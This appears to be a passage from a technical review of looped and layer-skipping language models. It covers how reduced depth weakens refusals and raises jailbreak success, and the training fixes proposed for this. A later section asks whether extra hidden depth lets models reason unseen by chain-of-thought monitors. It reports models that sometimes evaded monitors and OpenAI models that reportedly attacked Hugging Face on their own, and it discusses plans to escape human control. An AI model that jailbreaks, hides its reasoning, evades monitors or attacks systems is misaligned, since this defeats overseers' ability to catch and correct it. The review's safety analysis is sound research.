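Azizi and colleagues found that fewer loops made the model less safe against simpler jailbreaks. They put 100 harmful requests into three widely used templates, none of them tuned to a particular depth. One template discourages refusals, one dictates how the answer must begin, and one asks for a reply in the voice of an amoral fictional character.

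At full depth, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gave real help with 8.0% of the plain requests. (The 3.5% in the previous section comes from the full set of 260 prompts.) Running one loop without a template raised the rate to 44.7%, and using the character template at full depth raised it to 71.7%. One loop with the template raised it to 83.0%.

Azizi and colleagues describe the two effects as adding up, but the figures fit multiplication better. The model withheld real help from 92.0% of plain requests at full depth, 55.3% at one loop and 28.3% with the template. If the loop count and the template acted independently, the share withheld with both would be

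$$0.920\times\frac{0.553}{0.920}\times\frac{0.283}{0.920}\approx 0.170$$

which gives 83.0% harmful compliance, exactly as measured. With only 100 prompts, such a close match is partly luck. But it suggests that the template works about as well on whatever resistance remains at one loop as it does at full depth.

The results at two loops matter more in practice because an operator is more likely to choose that setting. Harmful compliance rose only from 8.0% to 9.0% on plain requests, but it rose from 11.0% to 26.0% with the template that discourages refusals and from 29.8% to 46.2% with the template that dictates the opening. An operator who halved the loop count and then retested only plain requests would see almost no change.

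Depth matters less when a template already works well, because the model already refuses few requests. The character template got harmful help from the base Ouro-1.4B on 70.1% of requests at full depth, and on at most 72.1% at any loop count.

### Random noise in the looped state

Disturbances in a looped block can grow with each pass, so noise might eventually make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the loop's initial state at the last prompt token. Across all models and noise levels, at most 4% of answers to safety prompts were jailbreaks.

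Models that re-read the prompt on every loop were almost unaffected, even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state. This was expected, since their training starts from random states. Huginn's refusal rate stayed at 7%, but a rate that low left few refusals for the noise to remove.

Ouro, which receives the prompt only once, tolerated noise as large as the state. With noise twice that size, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently, but the share of safety requests it refused fell from 73% to 25%. Of the 73 refusals that changed to another kind of answer, only 12 became answers that followed the harmful request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 started reasoning but never reached an answer. Noise four times the size of the state wiped out the prompt, and the model wrote broken or unrelated text.

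Random noise is a poor stand-in for a deliberate attack, however. Ouro's state has 2,048 numbers, and a random vector of that length points almost entirely away from any particular direction. Its typical component along one chosen direction is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2048}}\approx 2.2\%$$

of its length. By contrast, when Azizi and colleagues removed the refusal direction itself, Ouro-1.4B stopped refusing most harmful prompts. Both kinds of change require access to the model's internal state, which someone who only sends prompts doesn't have.

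### Are looped models easier to hijack than ordinary ones?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether looping itself makes a model easier or harder to jailbreak. That would require trying the same jailbreaks on a looped and an ordinary model with the same training data and refusal training. Wang and colleagues attacked only Ouro, a looped model, and Azizi and colleagues gave their ordinary models only plain requests, not jailbreaks.

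Ordinary models differ greatly in how often jailbreaks succeed against them. Li and Harris tried a set of human-written jailbreaks on two such models at full depth and got unsafe answers 9.0% of the time from Llama 3 8B and 38.3% from Qwen2.5-7B. Ouro's average attack success rates, 50% for the smaller model and 66% for the larger, look high, but comparing them with an unrelated ordinary model's rate could reveal more about the models' safety training than about looping.

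The nearest matched comparison involves layer skipping. On the same human-written jailbreaks, Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 9.0% to 55.4% with FlexiDepth and to 45.6% with DiffSkip. On a second set of attacks, it rose from 4.5% to 41.0% with FlexiDepth and to 34.5% with DiffSkip. These increases are far larger than those on plain requests, so skipping layers can make an ordinary model much easier to jailbreak. The comparison doesn't test looping, and the adapters may again have caused part of the increase.

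Models that replace written reasoning with a few internal vectors also provide some evidence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, added five tokens, chosen using the model's weights, before school mathematics problems. The accuracy of one such model, CODI, fell from 56.0% to 3.9%. The accuracy of CODI's base model, Llama 3.2 1B, which reasons in writing, fell only from 40.7% to 25.3%.

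The attacks lowered accuracy partly by changing the model's hidden reasoning. When Chen and colleagues gave CODI the vectors it had produced for the unaltered questions, its accuracy on the attacked questions rose from 2.7% to 25.7%. They suggest that a written chain of thought gives a model more chances to correct an early mistake. These findings may be relevant to looped models, but the models tested don't repeat a block of layers for each token as Ouro does, and the attacks caused wrong answers rather than harmful ones.

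An adjustable loop count gives an attacker several versions of the same model to try, an advantage that fixing the count removes. It remains unclear whether looping itself makes a model easier to jailbreak.

### Steering a router or an exit gate

Slowdown attacks manipulate exits and gates to increase computation. An attacker might instead manipulate them to change the answer, for example by making a model skip the layers that a refusal depends on. Ordinary misclassification attacks already have a similar effect on early-exit image classifiers. There are no known attacks of this kind on a language model's exit gate or mixture-of-depths router.

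An attacker who controls only the prompt might find it hard to bypass a refusal by changing which layers the model skips. Li and Harris found that skipping a single later layer rarely turned a refusal into compliance, so the attacker would probably have to influence several routing decisions at once.

Mixture-of-experts models provide the nearest evidence that prompts can influence routing in this way. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that jailbreak wording sends requests along unusual routes. *RouteHijack* (2026) reports an attack that reduced the use of experts linked to safe behaviour by an average of 23%. According to *Misrouter* (2026), earlier attacks typically assumed full control of the running model, which an outsider using a hosted service doesn't have.

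Requests that share a batch may also affect one another. *Large Language Lobotomy* (2026) cites work that exploits routing across a batch to corrupt answers and disrupt the service. These results make an attack on a depth router plausible, but they don't show it would work, because expert routers don't control depth.

### Who can set the loop count

Anyone who runs an open model such as Ouro or Huginn can choose the loop count. They can already weaken its refusals by retraining it or removing its refusal direction, so running fewer loops only makes this easier.

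The operator of a hosted model normally sets its depth, and Azizi and colleagues point out that choosing a low depth to save money makes other people's jailbreaks more effective. Users can influence the depth only if the system lets it vary with the prompt or the load. GLM-5.4 uses a fixed depth, so its users cannot change it.

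## Training models to stay safe at every depth

The easiest repair would be to allocate loops better without changing the weights. If an exit rule gave harmful requests more loops than harmless ones, it would protect refusals as a side effect. Azizi and colleagues looked for this effect in Ouro but didn't find it. Ouro's exit gate was trained only on how much each loop improves prediction. At the threshold that stopped Ouro-1.4B-Thinking earliest, harmful prompts ran for an average of 2.439 loops and harmless ones for 2.397. The difference never exceeded 0.058 of a loop in any model at any threshold.

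The gate did help the base Ouro-1.4B in another way. With an average of 1.85 loops, the model had a refusal gap of 0.703, compared with 0.534 for two fixed loops and 0.712 at full depth. (These scores are from before the text filter.) Perhaps the gate, which decides token by token, gives extra loops to the few tokens that begin a refusal. In the two Thinking models, the gate did about as well as a fixed loop count with the same average, so Azizi and colleagues are right that nobody can rely on it.

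They also simulated a rule that uses one loop count for harmful prompts and another for the rest, with the harmful prompts labeled in advance. On Ouro-1.4B, the rule's refusal gap ranged from 0.060 below to 0.111 above that of a fixed depth with the same average loop count. Such a rule has little to gain because, with fewer loops, this model refuses fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, so it handles both kinds of prompt worse.

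A per-prompt oracle did far better, with a gap of 0.896 at an average of only 1.52 loops. It knows how the model answered each prompt at all four depths, and picks the shallowest depth that gave the right behaviour. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the right depth depends on the individual prompt and not on whether it is harmful. But an oracle that chooses among four recorded answers also profits from luck. Suppose a model refused every prompt with a probability of one half, independently at each depth. The oracle would fail on a harmful prompt only if all four answers complied, and on a harmless one only if all four refused, so the gap would be

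$$\big(1-0.5^4\big)-0.5^4=0.875$$

for a model that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart at all. Real answers at different depths aren't independent, so luck probably explains less of Ouro's result than this, but the 0.896 is weak evidence that a practical rule could do much better.

### Refusal training at a random loop

Training works better. Azizi and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to Ouro-1.4B and taught it to refuse in three ways, with the same examples each time. The usual way scores only the output of the last loop. The second scores a mixture of all the loops' outputs, weighted by the exit gate. The third draws one of the four loops at random for each example and scores that loop's output. If *ℓ<sub>k</sub>* is the loss at loop *k*, the random draw gives on average

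$$\mathbb E[L]=\tfrac14(\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3+\ell_4)$$

so every depth gets direct practice at refusing.

| Training | Harmful compliance, 1 loop | Harmless refused, 1 loop | Harmless refused, 2 loops | Harmless refused, 4 loops | School mathematics, 1 loop | School mathematics, 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 40.0% | 15.1% | 15.0% | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Last loop | 0.9% | 86.5% | 44.9% | 23.6% | 31.7% | 80.0% |
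| Gate mixture | 0.9% | 92.6% | 37.3% | 23.6% | 31.7% | 84.2% |
| Random loop | 0.8% | 58.5% | 27.5% | 17.6% | 30.0% | 78.3% |

All three nearly eliminate harmful answers at one loop, so they would score about the same on a test that used only harmful prompts. They differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. After training on the last loop, the one-loop model refuses 86.5% of them, too many for a usable product. Training on random loops lowers this to 58.5%, which is still above the 40.0% the model refused before any training. At two loops, a more realistic setting, the figure is 27.5%.

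Three repetitions with different random seeds gave the same ordering. When run for one loop, the random-loop models refused 45% to 61% of harmless prompts, while the last-loop models refused 87% to 92%.

Azizi and colleagues report that random-loop training does not reduce accuracy at full depth, because the mathematics score stayed at 78.3%. Over the three repetitions, the score averaged 75.0%, or about four fewer problems solved out of 120, which could easily be chance. The drop at one loop is larger, from 43.3% to 30.0%, and occurs with all three kinds of training.

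Random-loop training kept Huginn's harmful compliance at or below 4.0% at every tested depth from 1 to 32 loops, whereas last-loop training had left it at 19.4% at four loops. However, at one loop the refusal gap was 0.003, so the model refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones and wasn't useful at that depth. From four loops upwards, the gap was slightly smaller than after last-loop training (0.379 against 0.453 at four loops).

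Pretraining runs into a similar difficulty at one loop. Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *One Model to Loop Them All*, trained language models to work at several loop counts, which they compare to a reasoning-effort setting. Drawing the loop count uniformly still left one-loop accuracy below that of an ordinary model. They got it back, or nearly so, by changing how each pass updates the state and by forcing a rotating share *f* of the processors to run a single loop. With *K* possible loop counts, the chance of training at one loop becomes

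$$p_1=\frac1K+\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)f$$

or 32.5% instead of 25% for *K* = 4 and *f* = 0.1. Refusal training might benefit from the same extra weight on one loop, but nobody has reported trying it.

### SafeBridge

Wang and colleagues designed SafeBridge to stop jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests. They first train Ouro on demonstrations in which the model drafts an answer, checks whether it is safe and then responds or refuses. SafeBridge then makes two changes to the trained network.

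The first lets each loop behave a little differently although the layers are shared. After layer *k* in loop *d*, the model rescales and shifts the layer's output *u*, entry by entry:

$$z=u\odot\big(1+\tanh a_{d,k}\big)+b_{d,k}$$

Both *a* and *b* start at zero, where they have no effect. Training can then scale each entry by a factor between 0 and 2. Only loops two, three and four have these controls.

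The second is a link, or bridge, from loop two to later loops. It adds a copy of the state after loop two, through a learned gate *v<sub>d</sub>* that starts closed:

$$h^{(d)}=\mathrm{Norm}\big(z^{(d)}+\tanh(v_d)\odot h^{(2)}\big)$$

In Ouro-1.4B, which has 24 layers and a state of 2,048 numbers, the controls add 3 × 24 × 2 × 2,048 = 294,912 parameters and the two gates add another 4,096, together about 0.02% of the model. However, the training also updates all the original weights.

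Wang and colleagues chose loop two because it was relatively safe. After the demonstrations, jailbreaks succeeded against the smaller model 3.3% of the time at two loops, compared with 42.5% at four. But at two loops that model also refused 62.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so a general tendency to refuse accounted for much of its safety.

Training then uses preference pairs, plus a label for each response, *η* = +1 if it is safe and −1 if not. Let *r<sub>d</sub>*(*y*) be how much training has raised the log-probability of response *y* at loop *d*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method, uses only the ranking:

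$$p_d=-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,[\,r_d(y^+)-r_d(y^-)\,]\big)$$

SafeBridge adds a penalty for each response *y*:

$$b_d(y)=\log\big(1+e^{\,1-q_d(y)}\big),\qquad q_d(y)=0.1\,\eta\,r_d(y)$$

The penalty falls when a safe response becomes more likely or an unsafe one less likely. It makes up 85% of the combined loss, and the DPO ranking loss makes up 15%. If both responses in a pair are unsafe and training raises the log-probability of the preferred one by 10, the ranking loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, which would be an improvement under DPO alone. But the penalty on that response rises from 1.31 to 2.13, so the combined loss goes up.

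Two further terms deal with depth. The first emphasises the loop with the highest loss by taking a smooth maximum across loops. With losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 at the three loops, the smooth maximum is 0.89, whereas the average is 0.5. SafeBridge adds half of the smooth maximum to half of the average. The second term is a consistency penalty, which grows when the safety score *q* of a response falls from one loop to the next. It holds the earlier score fixed, so training can't reduce the penalty by lowering that score.

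| Training | Ouro-1.4B, plain requests | Ouro-1.4B, jailbreaks | Ouro-2.6B, plain requests | Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 65.7% |
| Demonstrations | 21.2% | 23.8% | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| DPO on the last loop | 17.7% | 21.1% | 37.4% | 44.9% |
| DPO averaged over loops | 19.6% | 21.9% | 39.4% | 45.2% |
| SafeBridge | 3.9% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 9.9% |

The average success rate across all attacks and depths fell from 50.44% to 4.56% on the smaller model and from 65.66% to 9.85% on the larger. Scores on all six tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming were higher than the original model's at full depth, though much of that gain came from the demonstrations.

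SafeBridge's improvement over the other trained models may be somewhat overstated. After training on the demonstrations, Ouro-2.6B's rate of harmful answers to plain requests at four loops rose from 28% to 69%, which is odd for safety training. The draft-then-check format probably contributed, because the classifier can label a response harmful because of its draft even when the model then refuses. In the published examples, SafeBridge's responses are refusals without such a draft.

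### Why averaging the preference loss didn't help

Averaging DPO over the four loops did slightly worse than DPO on the last loop alone, even though it resembles random-loop training, whose loss is also an average over depths. Wang and colleagues conclude that applying an ordinary loss at several depths isn't enough.

The makeup of the preference data may be a more specific reason. Of the 73,907 preference pairs, 44% contain two unsafe responses and 41% contain two safe ones. Only 15% contain a safe response preferred over an unsafe one. Averaging DPO therefore spreads a weak safety signal over more loops, while random-loop training trains each loop on explicit refusals. Removing the safety-label penalty from SafeBridge did more damage than removing any other part, raising average attack success on one test set from 4.4% to 20.8%.

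Better pairs alone aren't enough, though. SafeDPO is a variant of DPO that discards pairs with two unsafe responses and ranks safe responses first. It trained only the last loop, and its attack success rate on the smaller model was 20.9%, almost the same as DPO's. The controls for individual loops also matter, since removing them raised SafeBridge's attack success rate to 15.4%. When all the loops share every weight, a correction for one loop can disrupt another.

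### SafeDepth: learning routes from finished answers

Layer skipping needs a different fix, because the harm depends on which layers a token skips, not only how many. SafeDepth, which Li and Harris built for Llama 3 8B, freezes the original weights and trains a router and adapters, much as FlexiDepth does. Its router can skip any of the 32 layers and takes into account whether a token belongs to the prompt or the answer.

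The first stage trains the router to save computation without degrading the text. The second stage uses trial and error to find which of thousands of routing decisions made an answer unsafe. It takes a request that got an unsafe answer, reverses the decision at one layer for the whole prompt, and generates the complete answer again. If the new answer is safe, the method returns to the original route and reverses that layer's decision for one token at a time. A change counts as a success only if the answer is safe, complete and not stuck in repetition. When no single change works, the method tries small combinations of changes.

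The router then learns to score the successful changes *P* above the rest of the tested candidates *C*:

$$L=-\log\frac{\sum_{G\in P}e^{S(G)}}{\sum_{G\in C}e^{S(G)}}$$

where *S*(*G*) is the router's score for change *G*. With four candidates, equal scores and one success, the loss is log 4, or 1.39, and it falls as the successful change pulls ahead. Changes can go in either direction, so the router may learn to skip a layer that made an answer worse. Harmless requests serve as controls against new refusals. In use, the router simply applies what it has learned, with no judge and no second attempt.

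| Test | Full Llama | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak: unsafe answers | 8.33% | 41.67% | 30.21% |
| Human-written jailbreaks: unsafe answers | 9.00% | 55.44% | 25.25% |
| HarmBench, plain requests: unsafe answers | 3.77% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| XSTest, harmless requests: refusals | 4.40% | 12.00% | 4.00% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 66.95% | 65.52% | 58.79% |

On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth still gives unsafe answers more than three times as often as full-depth Llama. If that test had 96 prompts, SafeDepth gave 11 fewer unsafe answers than FlexiDepth, a difference that could be chance. The result on human-written jailbreaks is more convincing, because the drop in unsafe answers is much larger and the router's safety training used a different set of prompts. SafeDepth also loses eight points on the knowledge test, which is hard to reconcile with Li and Harris's statement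 that it largely preserves task performance.

### What the repairs cost and what nobody has attacked

SafeDepth performs best on harmless requests, but it also leaves more harmful answers than the other methods. SafeBridge has a weak spot at two loops, where the smaller Ouro refuses 51.6% of the XSTest prompts, against 7.6% before any training. At four loops it refuses 6.0%. Random-loop training is weakest at one loop, and an average over depths would hide both problems.

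Random-loop training takes the fewest resources, with 2,400 examples and a small adapter. SafeBridge needs about 80,000 demonstrations and three passes over the preference pairs, though each run fits on one graphics processor. SafeDepth's search is slow because it generates an answer for each layer it tries, then one for each prompt token at one promising layer. With 32 layers and a 100-token prompt, that is 132 answers to a single request.

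SafeDepth is meant to save computation after training. On school mathematics, it needed 30% less arithmetic than full-depth Llama, partly because its answers were shorter. On WildJailbreak, it needed 35% more, because full-depth Llama refused more often and refusals are short. Those extra refusals also made full-depth Llama safer on that test.

None of the three repairs has been tested against an attacker who adapts to it. Wang and colleagues built their jailbreaks once and reused them against every trained version, so they never searched for jailbreaks against SafeBridge itself. Even so, when an attacker could try four prompts, one built for each depth, 24% to 26% of requests succeeded against the larger SafeBridge model, depending on the method. Azizi and colleagues used two ready-made templates that their training hadn't included. With the fictional-character template, harmful compliance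 at the worst depth fell from 72.1% to 23.3% after random-loop training. Li and Harris used published jailbreak sets. These rates are best read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

The tested models are also small. Random-loop training was tested on Ouro-1.4B and Huginn, SafeBridge on the two base Ouro models, and SafeDepth only on Llama 3 8B.

### Testing each depth that users will get

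Azizi and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations report a curve over depth instead of one number. Operators should test a model at every depth they will serve, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts and jailbreaks. Checking only the shallowest and deepest settings isn't enough, because vulnerability can peak between them. After training on demonstrations, Ouro-2.6B was most vulnerable to jailbreaks at three loops, with a success rate of 62.9%, compared with 34.5% at one loop and 43.7% at four.

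Training at neighbouring depths also does not replace training at the depth the model will use. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* describes a model trained with two to four loops. Its loss was 2.93 at two loops and 4.60 at one loop, where it was unusable. SafeBridge's training likewise scored only loops two to four, and one loop remains its weakest setting, where it answers 15% to 17% of plain requests harmfully.

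The rule already applies to a released product. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents an open looped model from NVIDIA that an operator can run at a different loop count for each request. NVIDIA trained it with a single loop for about the first three-quarters of pretraining and with one to four loops after that. The reinforcement learning included safety tasks, so the model may well stay safer than Ouro as the loop count changes. But the main results, at one, two and four loops, cover 12 tests of coding, reasoning, instruction following and knowledge, and don't include any tests of refusals.

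That gap matters more because, during reinforcement learning, prompts that the model handled badly at one loop were more likely to run at deeper loops. This makes sense for hard mathematics, but when the one-loop model failed to refuse a harmful request, it meant less training on that request at the depth where the model failed. The effect may be small, since the assignment was mostly random and four-sevenths of all prompts still ran at one loop.

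The number of tests grows with the square of the number of depths offered if jailbreaks built for each depth are tested at every depth. A model served at four loop counts has 16 combinations to test, while a model served at two has four. Separate loop counts for reading and writing would multiply the combinations again, so offering fewer depths is itself a safety measure.

A depth used only for drafting doesn't need its own refusal test. Dory can draft tokens with one loop and check them with four, much as LayerSkip does with layers, so users get the four-loop model's behaviour.

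## Whether extra loops hide reasoning from monitors

Developers rely heavily on reading how their models reason, but the computation that a looped model does between two tokens leaves no text to read. Anyone can still check a refusal or a harmful answer, because it appears in the output.

In 2025, OpenAI said that monitoring chains of thought had helped it catch misaligned behaviour in a model it was training, as Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts. Chains of thought also helped outsiders work out what happened in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the investigation by the safety organisation Redwood Research, said that a lack of transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor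 How AI ‘Thinks.’*

A chain of thought can leave out what decided the model's answer, but it is still informative because a model can't solve a long problem without writing some of the steps down.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and returns to the bottom only through a written token. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones at the same layer, but the result still goes into the next layer up. A hidden chain of reasoning in a 32-layer model can therefore have at most 32 steps, even if it spans a thousand tokens.

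Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compare this with designs that lack the restriction. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from token to token, so each token can add a step. Some experimental models feed their final state straight back in as the next input without turning it into a token, so each round of hidden reasoning adds the full stack. For 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, the longest hidden chains are roughly:

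| Design | Layer-steps without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 32 |
| Looped transformer, four loops | 128 |
| Recurrent network | 1,032 |
| Final state fed back as input | 32,000 |

The restriction applies only to steps that depend on one another. A transformer can do a huge number of computations in parallel within one layer. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems, including one standard form of planning, can't be solved in a small number of sequential steps, however many processors work on them. This is the theoretical reason to expect elaborate plans to appear in the text. But the theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't give the number of steps a particular plan needs.

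### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare designs, because people disagree about what a layer is and some layers involve more sequential work than others. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore borrowed a measure called circuit depth. A circuit breaks a function into simple operations, such as adding two numbers. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, with four additions at once, then two, then one. A sum of *n* numbers takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps, rounded up. For a network that computes the function *f*,

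$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where *C* is any circuit that computes *f* and *P* is any path through it from input to output. The longest path sets how long the circuit takes if every operation runs as soon as its inputs are ready. Taking the minimum over circuits ignores needlessly roundabout ways of computing the same thing. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table would make almost any function look shallow.

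Opaque serial depth is the greatest serial depth of computation between points that the analyst marks as readable, such as the tokens a model writes.

Nobody can find the best circuit for a large network, but any circuit gives an upper limit on the number of steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, this limit ranges from 4,490 steps at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion. Text length has little effect on the limit. For the smallest model, the limit is 4,370 + 8 log<sub>2</sub> *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text's length adds eight steps.

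Whether extra loops hide reasoning from monitors depends on which points in the computation count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to judgement. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point, or whether training pushed that point towards human language and not strongly towards anything else.

### Redwood's version

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research first published a stricter rule on the organisation's blog in September 2026. They judge readability by how developers made the model. Pretraining must first have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, which can include code and images as well as prose. Developers must not then have added outputs that lack a human-understandable meaning, such as invented tokens or raw internal states, or changed the model to treat its tokens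 as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal state. They also must not send gradients back through a token during training, since that would shape the token to suit later layers instead of a reader.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break these conditions, even if it garbles the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues defined the conditions this way so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins. The drawback is that a model can have a low depth and still have an unreadable chain of thought.

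For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, a state of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, their measure is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

They allow more powerful basic operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, and they use several shortcuts to shorten the circuit. Their limit for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954 steps, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

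Depth has grown slowly. Across open models, it has risen with about the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If developers increase active parameters with the square root of training compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, then depth grows each year by a factor of

$$5^{1/8}\approx 1.22$$

and doubles in about three and a half years. Adding a second loop to the whole stack doubles it at once.

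The measure can also be misleading. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro model scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers contains two repeated rescaling operations, which add 12,200 steps in total. Each operation handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't hold any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### Thirty-two layers twice, or 64 layers once

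Suppose a model has 32 layers, a state of 4,096 numbers and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens. Each layer then contributes 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps.

| Design | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, run once | 32 | 32 | 2,624 |
| 32 layers, run twice | 32 | 64 | 5,248 |
| 64 layers, run once | 64 | 64 | 5,248 |
| 32 layers, run eight times | 32 | 256 | 20,992 |

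The second and third designs have the same depth. The 64-layer model can compute anything the looped one can, because its upper 32 layers could hold copies of the lower 32. So looping adds no capacity for hidden reasoning at equal depth and width.

The two models differ in the last row. No open model with a readable chain of thought exceeded a depth of 17,000 in Redwood's comparison. An operator could take the looped model past that depth just by raising the number of loops to eight, provided the model still worked at that setting. The 64-layer model would need another 192 layers of trained weights to get as deep.

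These figures assume that each loop has its own keys and values. Sheffield and colleagues point out that if loops at different depths share cache entries, depth can grow with the number of tokens. This can happen when each loop overwrites the previous loop's entries, as in the cache that did not lower Huginn's mathematics score. The first loop on a new token then reads the final loop's entries for earlier tokens, so information returns from the final loop to the first without passing through text. With eight loops, a hidden chain through a 100-token answer could be 800 passes long instead of eight.

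Starting each token's loop from the previous token's final state saves Huginn a loop or two but opens the same route. An operator might adopt either trick to save memory or time, without thinking of it as a safety decision. Reusing the first pass's entries in the second, as GLM-5.4 does for distant text, does not open this route because information still only moves up.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

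On 1 September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. The article likened the method to Huginn's and said that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible, according to an essay published the next day, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

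Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused in the post where he said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post doesn't mention looping, but he promised to share more about the architecture later. When Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to the post. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said they had limited Astra's looping, which would confirm that it loops.

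Outsiders therefore don't know whether Astra loops, how many layers or passes a loop would involve, or whether anyone can change the count after training. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imprecise, because outsiders don't know the depth of that 2023 model. Sheffield and colleagues note that if OpenAI's later models were shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and still fit the statement. The essay's guess is three or four loops. None of this can be assumed to hold for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which may differ in architecture and monitorability.

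OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", which suggests that shorter reasoning isn't the whole explanation.

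OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, if those flags depend on reading the chain of thought, a less monitorable model would get fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributes the drop in monitorability to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo. Pachocki also says monitorability is declining for reasons unrelated to architecture. Their view carries weight because they know how Astra works, but outsiders can't check it. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think greater depth could well have contributed. The two explanations overlap, since extra depth is one way to make a model more capable.

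### The loop count as a dial

Greenblatt first said that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". After Pachocki's reply, he welcomed the openness about depth but said the statement would also fit a model with adjustable depth that OpenAI had set low for now. He wanted to know whether a little fine-tuning would let Astra use many more loops productively, whether it could already do an unusual amount of reasoning without writing it down, and whether the design would make large increases in depth natural in later models.

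Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and others feared a race towards deeper and deeper loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, made a similar point to Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. He asked OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications.

The essay replies that the difficulty of monitoring a model depends on its effective depth, not on whether it reaches that depth by looping. A 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, and perhaps slightly easier, because shared weights limit what the layers can do.

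This is correct, but it doesn't resolve Greenblatt's worry, because he is comparing today's setting with a later one. The essay's author accepts in the comments that looping makes later increases easier. A developer can do most of the training with few loops and then run more. An ordinary model's depth is fixed after training, and a deeper model needs more compute from the start.

Being able to change the loop count matters more if high counts are useful. So far the largest looped models use very few passes, and Ouro predicts text worse when it runs more loops than it did in training. Huginn tolerates many more, but it was trained on widely varying counts, and on most tests it gained almost nothing beyond 16 loops. A developer could therefore answer much of Greenblatt's question by publishing the range of loop counts used in training and the count in use.

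### How low a limit has to be

Geoffrey Irving thinks a limit on depth may reassure people too easily. He asked experts in circuit complexity about the argument, and their shared view was that a bound on depth is only useful if it is very low. If a model does hundreds of steps between tokens, he argues, the fact that it writes a token now and then guarantees little. (The essay takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since ordinary models already do more than a hundred smaller operations per token.)

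The researcher Fabien Roger set a much higher threshold. He counted a model as reasoning mainly in text unless it could do more than 100,000 sequential operations without passing through words. He estimated that GPT-3 does about 400 per token, so it would need about 250 loops to reach that threshold.

One piece of evidence favours Irving. Researchers have estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, models can do without any chain of thought. In open models, about 1.3 times as many layers went with tasks twice as long. If that held, doubling the number of layers would lengthen the tasks by a factor of

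$$2^{\,\log 2/\log 1.3}\approx 6$$

so "within a factor of two" could hide a large difference. The essay's author, who worked on the estimate, has little confidence in the exact figure. It also describes layers with their own weights, and repeating the same weights probably helps less.

Sheffield and colleagues base their argument on tasks that need a lot of sequential thought, such as a long-running plan to escape human control. They accept that a model can do some harmful things without much of it. They doubt that a model twice as deep as GPT-4 could devise a robust way around its monitors unseen, but think one ten or twenty times as deep might. Those numbers are guesses, and measuring what a given model can do without writing out its reasoning gives better evidence than its depth alone.

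### Testing looped models

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) tested whether looping itself could explain a drop like Astra's. It used eight tasks whose prompts contained a cue. In five tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition that the model should take into account. A second model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it openly relied on the cue.

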